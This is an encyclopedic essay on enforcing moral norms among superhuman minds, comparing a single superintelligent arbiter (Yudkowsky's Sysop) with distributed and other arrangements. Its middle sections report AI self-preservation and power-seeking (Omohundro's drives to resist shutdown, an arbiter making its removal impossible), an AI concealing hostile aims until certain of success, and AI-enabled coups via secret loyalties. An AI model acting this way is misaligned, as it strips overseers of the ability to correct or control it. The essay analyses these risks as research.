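# Enforcing Moral Norms among Superhuman Minds: A Central Arbiter and Its Alternatives

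## What enforcing norms among superhuman minds involves

Minds far more capable than humans may one day share a world with one another and with weaker beings. Enforcing moral norms among them means stopping the strong from wronging the rest. Writers have argued about this problem since about 2000, first on futurist mailing lists and later in papers and research notes. Much of the argument has been about one proposal, a single superintelligent judge and guardian, and possible alternatives to it.

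The owner of an enormous stock of computers could use part of it to run several million digital minds that can feel, and keep them in misery. The owner might be cruel, or might not care that other work causes suffering as a by-product. The computers would draw power and give off heat like any others, the victims could not call out, and the neighbours would lose nothing. To enforce a norm against this, someone would have to find out, decide that it is wrong, and stop it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated" inside a private computer. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that an abuser could design such minds to suffer more than any biological creature can.

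The case assumes that a computer can house a conscious mind. Bostrom and Shulman think it can, because they hold that consciousness depends on the structure of a computation and not on the material that carries it out. Other philosophers, including John Searle, have denied this. If they are right, the hidden victims do not exist, though superhuman machines could still wrong humans.

The Singularity is the supposed point after which minds more capable than humans drive events. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge took the core of the Singularity idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those tasks,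 so a superintelligent machine could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

### Four tasks

To enforce a norm, somebody has to make the rule, detect breaches, judge them, and punish or prevent them. Each step is harder because what goes on inside these minds is hidden.

A rule against torturing or enslaving minds is hard to write. Yudkowsky (2001), an AI theorist writing on a mailing list, supplied part of it when he wrote that creating a mind gives the creator no right to command or coerce it. Under that principle, an owner can't defend mistreating minds by calling them property. Bostrom and Shulman see nothing wrong with a contented digital actor who plays a character in pain, but if the actor imagines the character so fully that the character becomes a subject in its own right, that subject is suffering. They also point out that an owner could engineer a mind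 to consent to its own misery, in which case its consent would prove little. In a supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario for the coming decades, the AI Futures Project concedes that finding the exact bounds of torture and slavery might take real reflection by an advanced superintelligence. Whoever writes the rule may therefore need to be as capable as the minds it binds.

Ordinary policing would fail first at detection. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes conscious minds embedded at a low level of a larger system that behaves harmlessly. There could be trillions of them, and watching the system's behavior would not reveal them, so an enforcer would have to look inside. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run minds, including private computers. To make this less intrusive,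 they suggest a digital inspector with full access and published code, which would report whether a crime is under way and then delete its memory of the inspection.

The judge then has to decide which computations are minds, which of those minds suffer, and who is responsible. There is no accepted test even for whether a computation is a mind. An honest owner may have created minds without intending to, because a system that predicts human behaviour in great detail might run simulations that amount to people. Cutting the power would end the suffering but could also kill the minds that suffer, so even an enforcer with overwhelming force has to understand the system before acting.

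One agent could do all four jobs, or a different agent could do each. Human states mostly divide them among legislatures, police, courts and prisons.

### Prevention and punishment after the fact

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, Shavell (1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who enforces, and when they act. Timing matters most here. Prevention stops an act before it does harm, as a fence round a reservoir does. Punishment comes afterwards and deters others by making them fear the same treatment.

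Economists have a formula for the second method. If an act does harm *h*, and the authorities catch the offender with probability *p*, then a fine of *h*/*p* makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. For a harm of $1,000 and a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine is $4,000. A person who weighs gains against risks will then offend only when the gain exceeds the harm. Whether anyone should be free to buy the right to torture at that price is a separate question, and most people would say no. The formula also shows that punishment fails when the harm is large and detection is very unlikely. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of detection, the fine is a thousand times the harm, which for a large harm is more than any offender owns. For the owner of the hidden minds, *p* is very low and *h* is very high.

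Deterrence also assumes that offenders mind being punished. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of minds built to sacrifice themselves for a common goal would not, so sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever made the minds. Prevention avoids both difficulties, but it requires the enforcer to watch everybody, including the great majority who would never offend, and to act on predictions of what someone is about to do.

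### What changes when the parties are superhuman

The first problem is speed. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so has years, by the prisoner's own clock, to plan an escape. At that ratio, a year of thought takes about half a minute. If experience keeps pace with computation, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, hidden minds would experience some 2,700 years for each day an inspector is late. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* treats the link between computer speed and the speed of a mind as less clear. Either way, human courts would be too slow to be the first line of defence.

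Digital minds can also copy themselves. An offender can leave behind a thousand duplicates, and it is unclear whether punishing one punishes the others. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility, much as a person answers today for what he did years ago. Enforcers can be copied easily too, but identical copies share the same weaknesses. An attacker who owns one copy can experiment on it until some trick works, then use the trick on all the rest. This kind of shared failure, in which one cause makes several enforcers fail together, has no close human parallel, since no two police officers are identical.

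A mind that can rewrite itself might remove its own fear of punishment, or commit a crime and then delete the motive. Vinge doubted that ideas of good and evil would fit minds that split, merge and share thoughts at high bandwidth, because those ideas assume separate and unchanging persons. He still expected some notions of ethics to apply. His doubt matters more for judging than for the other tasks, because a court needs a defendant who is the same party as the culprit.

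Digital minds might be easier or harder to check than humans. One machine could in principle read another's code to see whether it means to keep a promise, which humans cannot do with each other. But cryptography can hide a computation from inspectors, and a cleverer party could plant what Bostrom and Shulman call Trojan horses, flaws in a jointly built enforcer that the other party cannot find. Whether digital minds will gain more from inspection or from concealment is an important open technical question.

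Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a research note on space settlement, concludes that enforcement between the stars has to be local and preventive. Punishment would not work at such distances. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, and each would have reason to leave the burden of responding to others. Remote inspection would not work either, because from far away a computer running blissful minds may look just like one running anything else.

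Punishment after the fact may also fail against some weapons. Physicists have speculated about false vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at light speed and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody knows whether an advanced civilisation could trigger it. If one could, a single reckless actor could leave no one to punish it. Forethought lists vast suffering alongside such weapons as a harm that one rogue star system could cause while its neighbours did nothing. The owner of the hidden minds is a small-scale example of such a harm. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) calls these outcomes suffering risks. As its title indicates, a superintelligence might either cause or prevent them.

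### Abuse of power and accidental error

An enforcer strong enough to inspect every computer is dangerous. An enforcer, or whoever controls it, abuses power by deliberately using it outside the enforcer's mandate. For example, an inspector sent to look for suffering minds might copy a computer owner's trade secrets or report the owner's politics to a ruler. Accidental error is harm from an enforcer's honest mistake or from a faulty rule or design.

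An enforcer can make two kinds of error. A wrongful sanction punishes or blocks someone who broke no norm, as when the inspector shuts down a theatre of contented digital actors. A missed violation is a breach that goes undetected or unstopped, as when the inspector passes an encrypted process that holds a million victims. Both are judged against the norm the society meant to uphold, so an enforcer that applies a badly drafted rule to the letter can still make either error. At a given level of skill, an enforcer that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer violations but wrongly sanction more innocent parties. Better information reduces both errors, but it usually requires deeper surveillance, which gives an abuser more information to exploit.

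If the builders of a powerful arbiter honestly try to give it good aims and fail, the case is hard to classify. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* describes how this might happen. Researchers with shallow insight build a system that can improve itself. Its values drift as it makes haphazard changes, until it becomes able to improve itself without further drift and permanently keeps whatever values it has at that moment. Such a system need not be hostile. A debate on Econlib (2016) repeats the stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine does not hate people, but their atoms are useful to it, and it has strong reason to appear friendly until it is nearly certain of success.

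This is an accidental error in its origin, since nobody intended it, but the arbiter's conduct is abuse, because it knows its mandate, exceeds it on purpose and hides the fact. The origin and the conduct call for different remedies. Careful design and testing address the origin, though a system that conceals its aims will pass tests of its behaviour. Rivals, vetoes and limits on what any enforcer can do address the conduct. They help against both a corrupt ruler and a misbuilt machine, provided that the machine is not clever enough to get around them. Appeals to conscience or reputation restrain some human officials but would not restrain the machine.

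### The arrangements and the tests

A central arbiter is one agent with the final power to judge and enforce across a whole society. One version is the Sysop of Yudkowsky (2001), a friendly superintelligence. All others would use matter and computation through the Sysop, which would go unnoticed "until you try to torture somebody". Under distributed enforcement, many independent minds detect and punish one another's breaches, and none has final power. In market-based enforcement, people buy, insure or trade protection, judgment and compliance. A constitutional arrangement sets rules in advance that limit what any enforcer may do and how the rules may change.

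The term "singleton" is broader than "central arbiter". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) applies it to any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, including a democratic world republic or even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. Distributed enforcement could therefore lead to a singleton without a central arbiter.

Five questions allow a comparison.

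1. How easily can an enforcer, or someone who captures it, abuse its power, and how far does the damage spread?
2. How many wrongful sanctions and missed violations should one expect, and do the enforcers err separately or all at once?
3. Does the arrangement protect those who cannot pay, vote, retaliate or leave? The hidden minds can do none of these.
4. Can anyone correct a bad rule or remove a bad enforcer? Bostrom observes that people can emigrate from a badly run state and that rival states can overtake or invade it, while a bad singleton has no outside from which help could come. The extreme failure is lock-in, when a rule or ruler becomes practically impossible to change.
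5. What must be true for the arrangement to work at all? Fehlinger (2001), replying to Yudkowsky, gave one such condition for the Sysop: it would have to out-think any coalition of the minds it governs.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a society of superintelligences, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophical argument and proposed designs can expose a contradiction or an overlooked case, but they show little about how often an arrangement would fail. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as the chance of detection or the cost of punishing, and are only as reliable as those assumptions. Historical cases involve real stakes and long periods, but the enforcers were humans of roughly equal strength who could not copy themselves and could usually see what their neighbours were doing. In laboratory experiments with people, a researcher can change one rule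 and observe the effect, though the experiments usually involve small sums of money and last an hour or two. Experiments with AI agents are the closest match, since the subjects are software that runs fast and in many copies. However, these agents are still well short of superintelligence, and their behaviour can change with the wording of their instructions or the next version of the model.

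## The case for and against one arbiter

The Sysop is named after the system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. In a mailing-list argument in March 2000, Yudkowsky told a sceptic, den Otter, to think of the Sysop as an operating system, not an enemy. Den Otter replied that an operating system could also be an enemy.

### How the Sysop would work

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the fullest description of the Sysop, a single operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. People would own their computing matter outright but use it through the Sysop's interface, just as a program today must go through the operating system to write to a disk. If a request would violate another citizen's rights, the interface would return an error and block the action. A person who hated interference could have an interface so transparent that he would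 notice it only if he tried to violate someone's rights, for example by turning some of his own matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

Communities could run their own systems, with their own rules, on top of the Sysop, which would step in if one of these systems let its owner create and abuse a mind. It would also keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, where some humans might choose to stay biological, to prevent anyone there from creating and tormenting a mind on a home computer. Yudkowsky suggested giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System. Because digital minds could copy themselves into poverty within seconds, anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it a minimum amount of matter and computing power.

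This scheme is almost entirely preventive, combining detection and judgment in one step each time someone asks to use matter. It is hardest to carry out for the hidden minds described in the previous section, because their owner asks only for electricity and memory, as every other user does.

Yudkowsky told the list in December 2001 that the Sysop was "a prediction, not a decision". He wanted to build a Friendly AI, meaning one that helps humans and does not harm them, and to leave the rest to it. He expected a Friendly AI to choose the Sysop arrangement because of certain facts about the world, and he would stop expecting this if someone showed that he had those facts wrong. In March 2001 he had also said that a Sysop would give up the role if some catastrophe made it harmful, and that people could then leave in their own lifeboat, even though torture might return among them.

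In 2000 he discussed the Sysop as something people might write themselves. But Brian Atkins (2001), his colleague at the Singularity Institute, reported in *Sysops and enlightened despots* that by August 2001 they had removed nearly all mention of the idea from their website.

Jeff Bone (2001), in *Sysop yet again*, found the new defence circular. Atkins had assured him that a mind that stayed friendly would not develop into something that wasn't worth the risks. On that view, every objection to the Sysop becomes a reason why a friendly mind would not choose it, and no objection can count against the project. But the arguments behind Yudkowsky's prediction are also arguments for having an arbiter, and they can be criticised.

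### Why one bad actor might be enough

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* imagines most of humanity living as software in peaceful, independent communities called polises. Yudkowsky doubted that such a peace could last, whether attack or defence turned out to be stronger. If attack is stronger and every new superintelligence founds its own polis, he argued, one will eventually be an aggressor, even if most are good. It will consume everybody who lacks the protection of an existing superintelligence. If defence is stronger, a ruling class can create what Yudkowsky called a hell polis, where it tortures trillions of minds and nobody outside can break in to stop it.

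The card comparison rests on arithmetic. If each new superintelligence independently has a probability *q* of being an aggressor, the chance that none of *n* superintelligences is an aggressor is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent for a hundred superintelligences and under 1 per cent for five hundred. If an arbiter stops later aggressors from arising, only the arbiter itself has to turn out well.

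However, the calculation assumes that a single aggressor is fatal. In a third case, between Yudkowsky's two, one attacker cannot overcome its neighbours but a large coalition can break into a single polis. Many minds acting together could then contain an aggressor and free the victims of a hell polis, and the argument for one arbiter would be much weaker. Yudkowsky thought that either attack or defence could win at the limit of technology.

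Atkins argued that all matter must eventually fall under someone's control, and that one malevolent superintelligence could wipe everybody out. He asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" His stable state could still change. He compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things and lets anything else grow on top of it. He thought humanity's survival of nuclear weapons so far was little guide to a world in which six billion individuals each held far greater powers.

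Another argument, which Yudkowsky gave in 2000, is that an arbiter will arise whether or not people want one. Minds that can upgrade themselves will do so at different rates. The first to get far enough ahead would see that somebody else might soon write a Sysop, and would write its own to avoid that risk. If this is right, people can influence only which arbiter they get. The argument assumes that the leader gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up or interfere.

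Bostrom gives reasons for a singleton that apply even if nobody commits murder. It could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space that uses up shared resources, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts without a singleton. It could also keep evolution from favouring kinds of mind that nobody would want to prevail. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because political units have already grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. These arguments support coordination at the highest level, which a world republic or a shared moral code might provide, but they do not show that one mind should do the judging and enforcing.

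In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argues for a single arbiter by ruling out the alternatives. Technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses are giving small groups an unprecedented power to do harm. Some scholars have proposed mass surveillance in response, but the spread of these technologies also weakens states' ability to enforce any law. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract. The argument depends on whether Torres has considered all the workable alternatives, and Torres presents the conclusion as how matters look from the present. The forum essay *Would concentration of power be bad* adds that the cost of training an advanced AI system falls quickly, so wider early spread of dangerous systems makes enforcement more intrusive and less effective.

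### Ownership and liberty

Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected to the interface itself, because the Sysop would restrict what he could do even with computing material made by his own machines. He blamed most of history's troubles on people who control resources that belong to others. He thought the usual case against anarchy, that people are too stupid and too slow to make it work, would not apply to superintelligences. He preferred freedom at the risk of destruction to safety in a cage, though he considered either better than the present.

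Atkins, answering another critic, said that a Sysop restricts the use of technologies against particular people, not the technologies themselves. This covers both the laser and the hidden minds, who are not the owner's property. Worley's choice would also expose his neighbours to the risk of destruction, including those who would have picked the cage. His complaint is stronger when the Sysop makes a mistake, because if the Sysop wrongly shut down the theatre of digital actors, the owner would have no second interface to turn to.

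A version of the complaint applies even if the Sysop never errs. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination. On this definition, people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that capacity is never used, so even a perfectly kind arbiter would dominate everybody. When a human institution dominates people, reformers can restructure its oversight or replace its officials. Rost points out that neither remedy applies when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

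Yudkowsky had in effect rejected this standard in 2001. If a nonhuman superintelligence does not want to boss anyone around, he wrote, its motives can protect people just as effectively as a law of physics that made interference impossible. He thought Worley's alternative, a substrate whose basic rules run without any conscious mind, would be less likely to frighten people but was also less plausible. Yudkowsky therefore judges the arbiter by what it would do rather than, as Pettit does, by what it could do. This can reassure only people who know the arbiter's motives, and they would be judging a mind far beyond their own.

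### What an arbiter could know

Anders Sandberg (2001), replying to Atkins, doubted that any arbiter could know enough. Some threats may be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can settle whether they are dangerous. For example, no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. An arbiter would have to either let unknown risks through or confine everyone to activities it can check, which would give up much of the open-ended growth that transhumanists like Sandberg hoped for. It might also run into something deadly while searching for threats, and everyone might then die because it had not let people scatter widely enough for some to survive.

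Atkins asked for an example and replied that a Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself to see what it does, and would warn everyone about anything it could not handle. But simulation does not overcome undecidability, since a program that behaves well for a million simulated years may misbehave in the next one. Simulating suffering minds in detail may also create suffering minds. The Sysop's task is still easier than Sandberg's argument suggests, because it can refuse a harmful request when it comes and need not predict whether a program will ever attempt harm. Refusing requests would not prevent harms that no single request reveals, such as a weapon built up from innocent-looking steps, or misery inside a permitted computation.

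Sandberg also had doubts about the amount of information an arbiter would have to handle. An enlightened despot needs accurate information about what everybody wants, and no human ruler can get it. A superintelligent arbiter would have to handle roughly as much information as the whole society processes, which would make it a sizeable part of that society, and its own activity would need analysing too. Whenever the rest of the society became more complex, the arbiter would have to grow to keep ahead. Sandberg concluded that either growth must stop or the society will end up using most of its resources to monitor itself.

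Atkins answered by distinguishing intelligence from capacity. A Sysop has to be as clever as the cleverest being under it, but it need not match their combined output. After evaluating something new, it could store a "recipe" for dealing with it, and it could place copies of itself wherever people settled. He expected the cost to be fairly stable, like that of electricity or government today.

Recipes would help with ordinary activity, which mostly repeats itself, but less against someone who deliberately makes every crime look new. A Sysop that only matches the cleverest individual also fails Fehlinger's condition that it must out-think any coalition of its subjects. Local copies bring back the problem of shared failure.

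Neither Sandberg nor Atkins had numbers to support his position. Sandberg thought the whole argument for a Sysop depended on two debatable assumptions: that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that the only way to handle them is to keep them in as few hands as possible. He preferred a messy, evolving society in which countermeasures emerge along with disasters. Atkins replied that Sandberg bore the burden of proof as much as he did, which seems fair.

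### A single point of failure

No arbiter can prevent every accident. Bone cited an actuarial estimate that humans free of disease, old age and deliberate violence would still live only about 600 years on average. He overstated the risk when he added that nearly all of them would be dead by 1,200, since about one in seven would still be alive if the yearly risk were constant. He also listed larger dangers, including nearby supernovae and clouds of dark matter, and doubted that anyone could simulate the world in enough detail to warn of them all. Atkins, whom Bone quotes from their exchange, thought a Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only 10 per cent of the bad things that happen.

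Atkins's reply holds against supernovae, which threaten a society with many enforcers just as much. But Bone had also pointed out that a disaster could more easily destroy a civilisation that runs on one world-sized computer than one that runs on a swarm of independent machines. Atkins wanted the Sysop to create "the most perfect universe possible", but Bone doubted that anyone could define this in a way that everyone would accept. Writing three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when security fears were already cutting into civil liberties, he thought it dangerous to ask such a powerful mind to make the world safe.

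Rost calls a single superintelligent authority a "catastrophic single point of failure", even one that has a limited mandate, has to seek periodic renewal, and tries to do its job. Such an authority could still decay, as human institutions do, and its intelligence would not help if the decay affected its goals.

The usual checks would not help much either. When a central bank's reasoning is opaque, legislators can still question its governor, judge its record on inflation and appoint someone else, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. But when an authority is far more capable than its overseers, all of these checks weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the authority does. Rost suggests that several superintelligences checking one another could remove the single point of failure. He does not think better design alone would solve the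 problem of domination, which he says requires new political theory.

Rost has in mind humans who live under one superintelligence. In a society of superhuman minds, some subjects would be much closer to the arbiter's level and might be able to check its work. Fehlinger's condition rules this out. A Sysop is effective because it can out-think every coalition of its subjects, but this also means that no coalition can reliably audit or correct it.

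Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that one region's mistakes do not affect everyone. This would not protect against a flaw in the arbiter itself, and Bostrom allows that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be stable forever.

### Would a designed mind want power?

Yudkowsky thought people fear such an arbiter because they are used to human rulers. In *Creating Friendly AI* he traced the human abuse of power to evolution. He imagined four rivals for the leadership of a tribe. The first openly wants the perks. The second wants to serve and claims no special talent. The third wants to serve and honestly overrates himself. The fourth wants the perks and lies about it. The third does best, because he can promise a great deal without telling a detectable lie. Over many generations, evolution favours people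 who seek power and sincerely believe they seek it for others.

Nothing similar has shaped a designed mind. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI is as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in favour of itself. Retaliation would not come naturally to it either. A young AI punched on the nose might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. He argued that complex instincts like these do not appear in source code by accident, so a Friendly AI had no good reason not to acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could. He added that this conclusion depended entirely on the claim that power corrupts only humans.

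If he was right, the main danger from an arbiter is accidental error rather than abuse of power. His example was an AI that runs a city's traffic and values nothing except getting people places on time. It might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic, without malice, because it has never occurred to it that this is bad. To prevent this, its builders would have to give it a better account of what matters before they gave it any power.

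Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, explains why the two dangers are hard to separate. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". These tendencies come from having goals, not from evolution. The traffic controller cannot reduce congestion if it is switched off, and it can probably do so better with more computers, so it has reasons to resist being switched off and to expand, even though it has no desire to rule. Yudkowsky's prediction in 2000 that the first mind to get ahead would write its own Sysop depends on similar reasoning.

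A central arbiter is an awkward case for this argument because its goal is to prevent wrongs. If it expects torture to resume after it is removed, that goal gives it a reason to make its removal impossible. Yudkowsky's assurance that a failing Sysop would step down does not cover an arbiter that is mistaken but confident, because it would not recognise its failure.

Omohundro and Yudkowsky do not contradict each other outright. Omohundro says that designers can counteract the drives, and Yudkowsky was counting on the designers. How hard their job is remains in dispute. Even in 2000, Yudkowsky put the chance of success between 10 and 70 per cent and defended the attempt as the best chance available. He later became much more pessimistic, as his warning in *What I Think, If Not Why* already suggested. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about superintelligence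 built with anything like present methods. His pessimism does not rule out a good arbiter in principle, but Yudkowsky, who had proposed the Sysop, came to expect that the first attempt at a superintelligence would go fatally wrong.

### Seizure by the builders

Even a mind with no ambition of its own can serve an ambitious person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They note that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could make these people unnecessary.

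The paper describes three ways this could happen. The head of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal only to himself. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, which might be very hard to detect. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous abilities for themselves. All three would apply to building a central arbiter, and whoever captured it would gain more power than they would by controlling any state.

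In March 2000 den Otter wanted Sysops that would answer fully to him once he had upgraded himself. Yudkowsky replied that if such a thing could be built safely, so could a safe protector of humanity, because whom the Sysop answers to "is not a basic architectural variable". He meant this to be reassuring, but it equally implies that a team that can build a protector of humanity can build a servant for itself by much the same methods. The selflessness that Yudkowsky valued would not stop them, because a mind with no interests of its own would have no self-interested reason to resist its owner.

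*Creating Friendly AI* aims at a partial answer, a Friendly AI that, in the ideal case, would do the right thing even if all of its programmers were wrong about what that was. This would protect people from builders who make honest mistakes, and perhaps from builders whom success later corrupts, but not from builders who never intended to make a Friendly AI. If a project's AI suddenly began to improve rapidly, Yudkowsky also wanted the project to tell one adviser at his institute and nobody else, because he feared a public panic. Such secrecy would keep outsiders from finding out whom the AI obeyed.

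A coup could also go wrong for the plotters. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to take power and could hardly use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had hidden aims, the builders' abuse would have given it a chance to pursue them, an error that the builders could not reverse.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share those systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to increase oversight of the leading projects and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Most of these safeguards need outsiders who can compare one system with another and refuse to cooperate. Once a central arbiter held final power, no outsider could overrule it, so the safeguards would have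 to succeed before anyone switched it on.

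## Many minds policing one another

Under distributed enforcement, no one has final power, so each mind must consider how the others will respond if it does wrong. Their simplest response is to stop cooperating with it.

### Retaliation and delay

Game theorists study this threat with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* what each player gets when both cooperate, and *P* what each gets when both defect, with *T* > *R* > *P*. If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, but if they meet repeatedly, either can threaten to answer a single defection by defecting forever.

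Suppose the victim needs *L* rounds to find out and respond. The cheat then collects *T* in each of those rounds and *P* in every later round, while an honest player gets *R* throughout. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. Adding up both streams of payoffs shows that honesty pays at least as well as cheating when *R* ≥ (1 − δ^*L*)*T* + δ^*L* *P*, which rearranges to

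δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the common textbook values *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the victim responds in the next round, δ must be at least 0.5. With a delay of ten rounds it must be at least about 0.93, and with a hundred rounds about 0.993. The threat therefore works only on someone who cares at least half as much about a payoff when retaliation begins as about the same payoff now.

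Delay can come from differences in speed as well as from distance. For a mind that runs a million times faster than a human and discounts the future by its own clock, a day is a very long delay, so only minds of similar speed could deter it. The chance that the relationship will end also lowers δ. If each round has a one-in-twenty chance of being the last, δ cannot exceed 0.95, and with these payoffs a threat delayed by 14 rounds would not deter even the most patient cheat.

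The threat also fails if the cheat loses nothing when cooperation ends. Then *P* is at least as large as *R*, the right-hand side is at least 1, and no δ below 1 is large enough. This happens when the cheat has destroyed the victim, or when the victim never had anything to withhold. The threat also fails if the breach is never discovered, because *L* is then infinite. The owner of the hidden suffering minds benefits from both failures.

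Permanent retaliation also works badly when players make mistakes. If a player wrongly perceives a breach once in every hundred rounds, cooperation lasts a hundred rounds on average and never returns. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who gave a keynote on societies of many AIs at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, favours a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, in which a player answers defection with defection but resumes cooperating when the other does. Forgiveness limits the damage from a wrongful sanction but also weakens the deterrent to cheating.

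### Who pays to punish

In a larger group, somebody has to punish cheats, usually at some loss to themselves. Everyone benefits when a cheat is punished, so each member would rather leave the job to others. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) studied this problem with a computer simulation.

The model has twenty agents. In each round, every agent has one opportunity to defect, which earns it 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. The probability that each of the others sees the defection varies between opportunities. An agent that sees it can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Agents differ in boldness (the risk of being seen that they will accept) and vengefulness (the probability that they punish a defection they see). After four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves and the lowest leave none, with occasional random changes.

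No agent gains by punishing, so vengefulness falls, boldness rises and the norm eventually collapses. Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing the norm. An agent that saw a defection and did not punish it could now lose 9 points. The norm held in all five runs of this version, each lasting 100 generations.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for a million generations each. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once boldness is low, agents defect rarely, and only when they are unlikely to be seen. An agent who sees a defection and doesn't punish it is therefore unlikely to be caught. Lenient agents lose fewer points because they punish less, so they multiply until defecting becomes safe again. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3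 points to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because more frequent defections gave agents more chances to catch those who failed to punish.

The original result also depended on extreme penalties. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for failing to punish to a tenth, along with the points an agent lost by imposing it, the norm collapsed quickly. They thought the smaller figures more realistic, since people may criticize someone who comes late to a meeting but rarely criticize colleagues who say nothing about it.

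Other replications are more favorable to the idea. *The evolution of metanorms* broadly supports Axelrod's results. It also finds that agents need not be equally ready to punish defectors and lenient bystanders, though Galan and Izquierdo doubted that a norm could last unless they were. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (2015) has agents learn instead of evolve, and lets them punish leniency only if they saw the original breach. It makes these changes on the grounds that the earlier model's assumptions are unreasonable for online networks and markets.

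Unlike the agents in Axelrod's model, superhuman minds could see a collapse coming, and they might stage mock breaches to check that their fellow enforcers still respond. However, the weakness that Galan and Izquierdo found is worst for crimes that are rare and well hidden, such as running suffering minds on a private computer. A metanorm will also sustain a cruel norm as readily as a kind one, and enforcers can punish a mind for refusing to join in persecution. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

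### Reading one another's code

Minds made of software might be able to inspect one another's code before acting, instead of waiting to punish a breach. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it moves. One possible program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, even if they play only once. Neither can gain by submitting something else, because any change makes the other program defect. However, because the programs must match exactly, two that differ only by a comma will both defect.

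Barasz and colleagues removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem holds that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *S* had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so *S* would be true. The formal system can prove this, so by the theorem it can prove *S*, and both FairBots find the proof. The method works even between programs written quite differently. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

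Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter on decentralised security, says that transparency changes the problem from what an entity would decide to what it can decide, given how its makers built it. Such transparency would come closer to meeting Pettit's standard of freedom than a promise of good motives does. But *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) warns that some of the abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to abilities to coerce. The ability to make binding commitments, for example, lets a mind make credible threats as well as credible promises.

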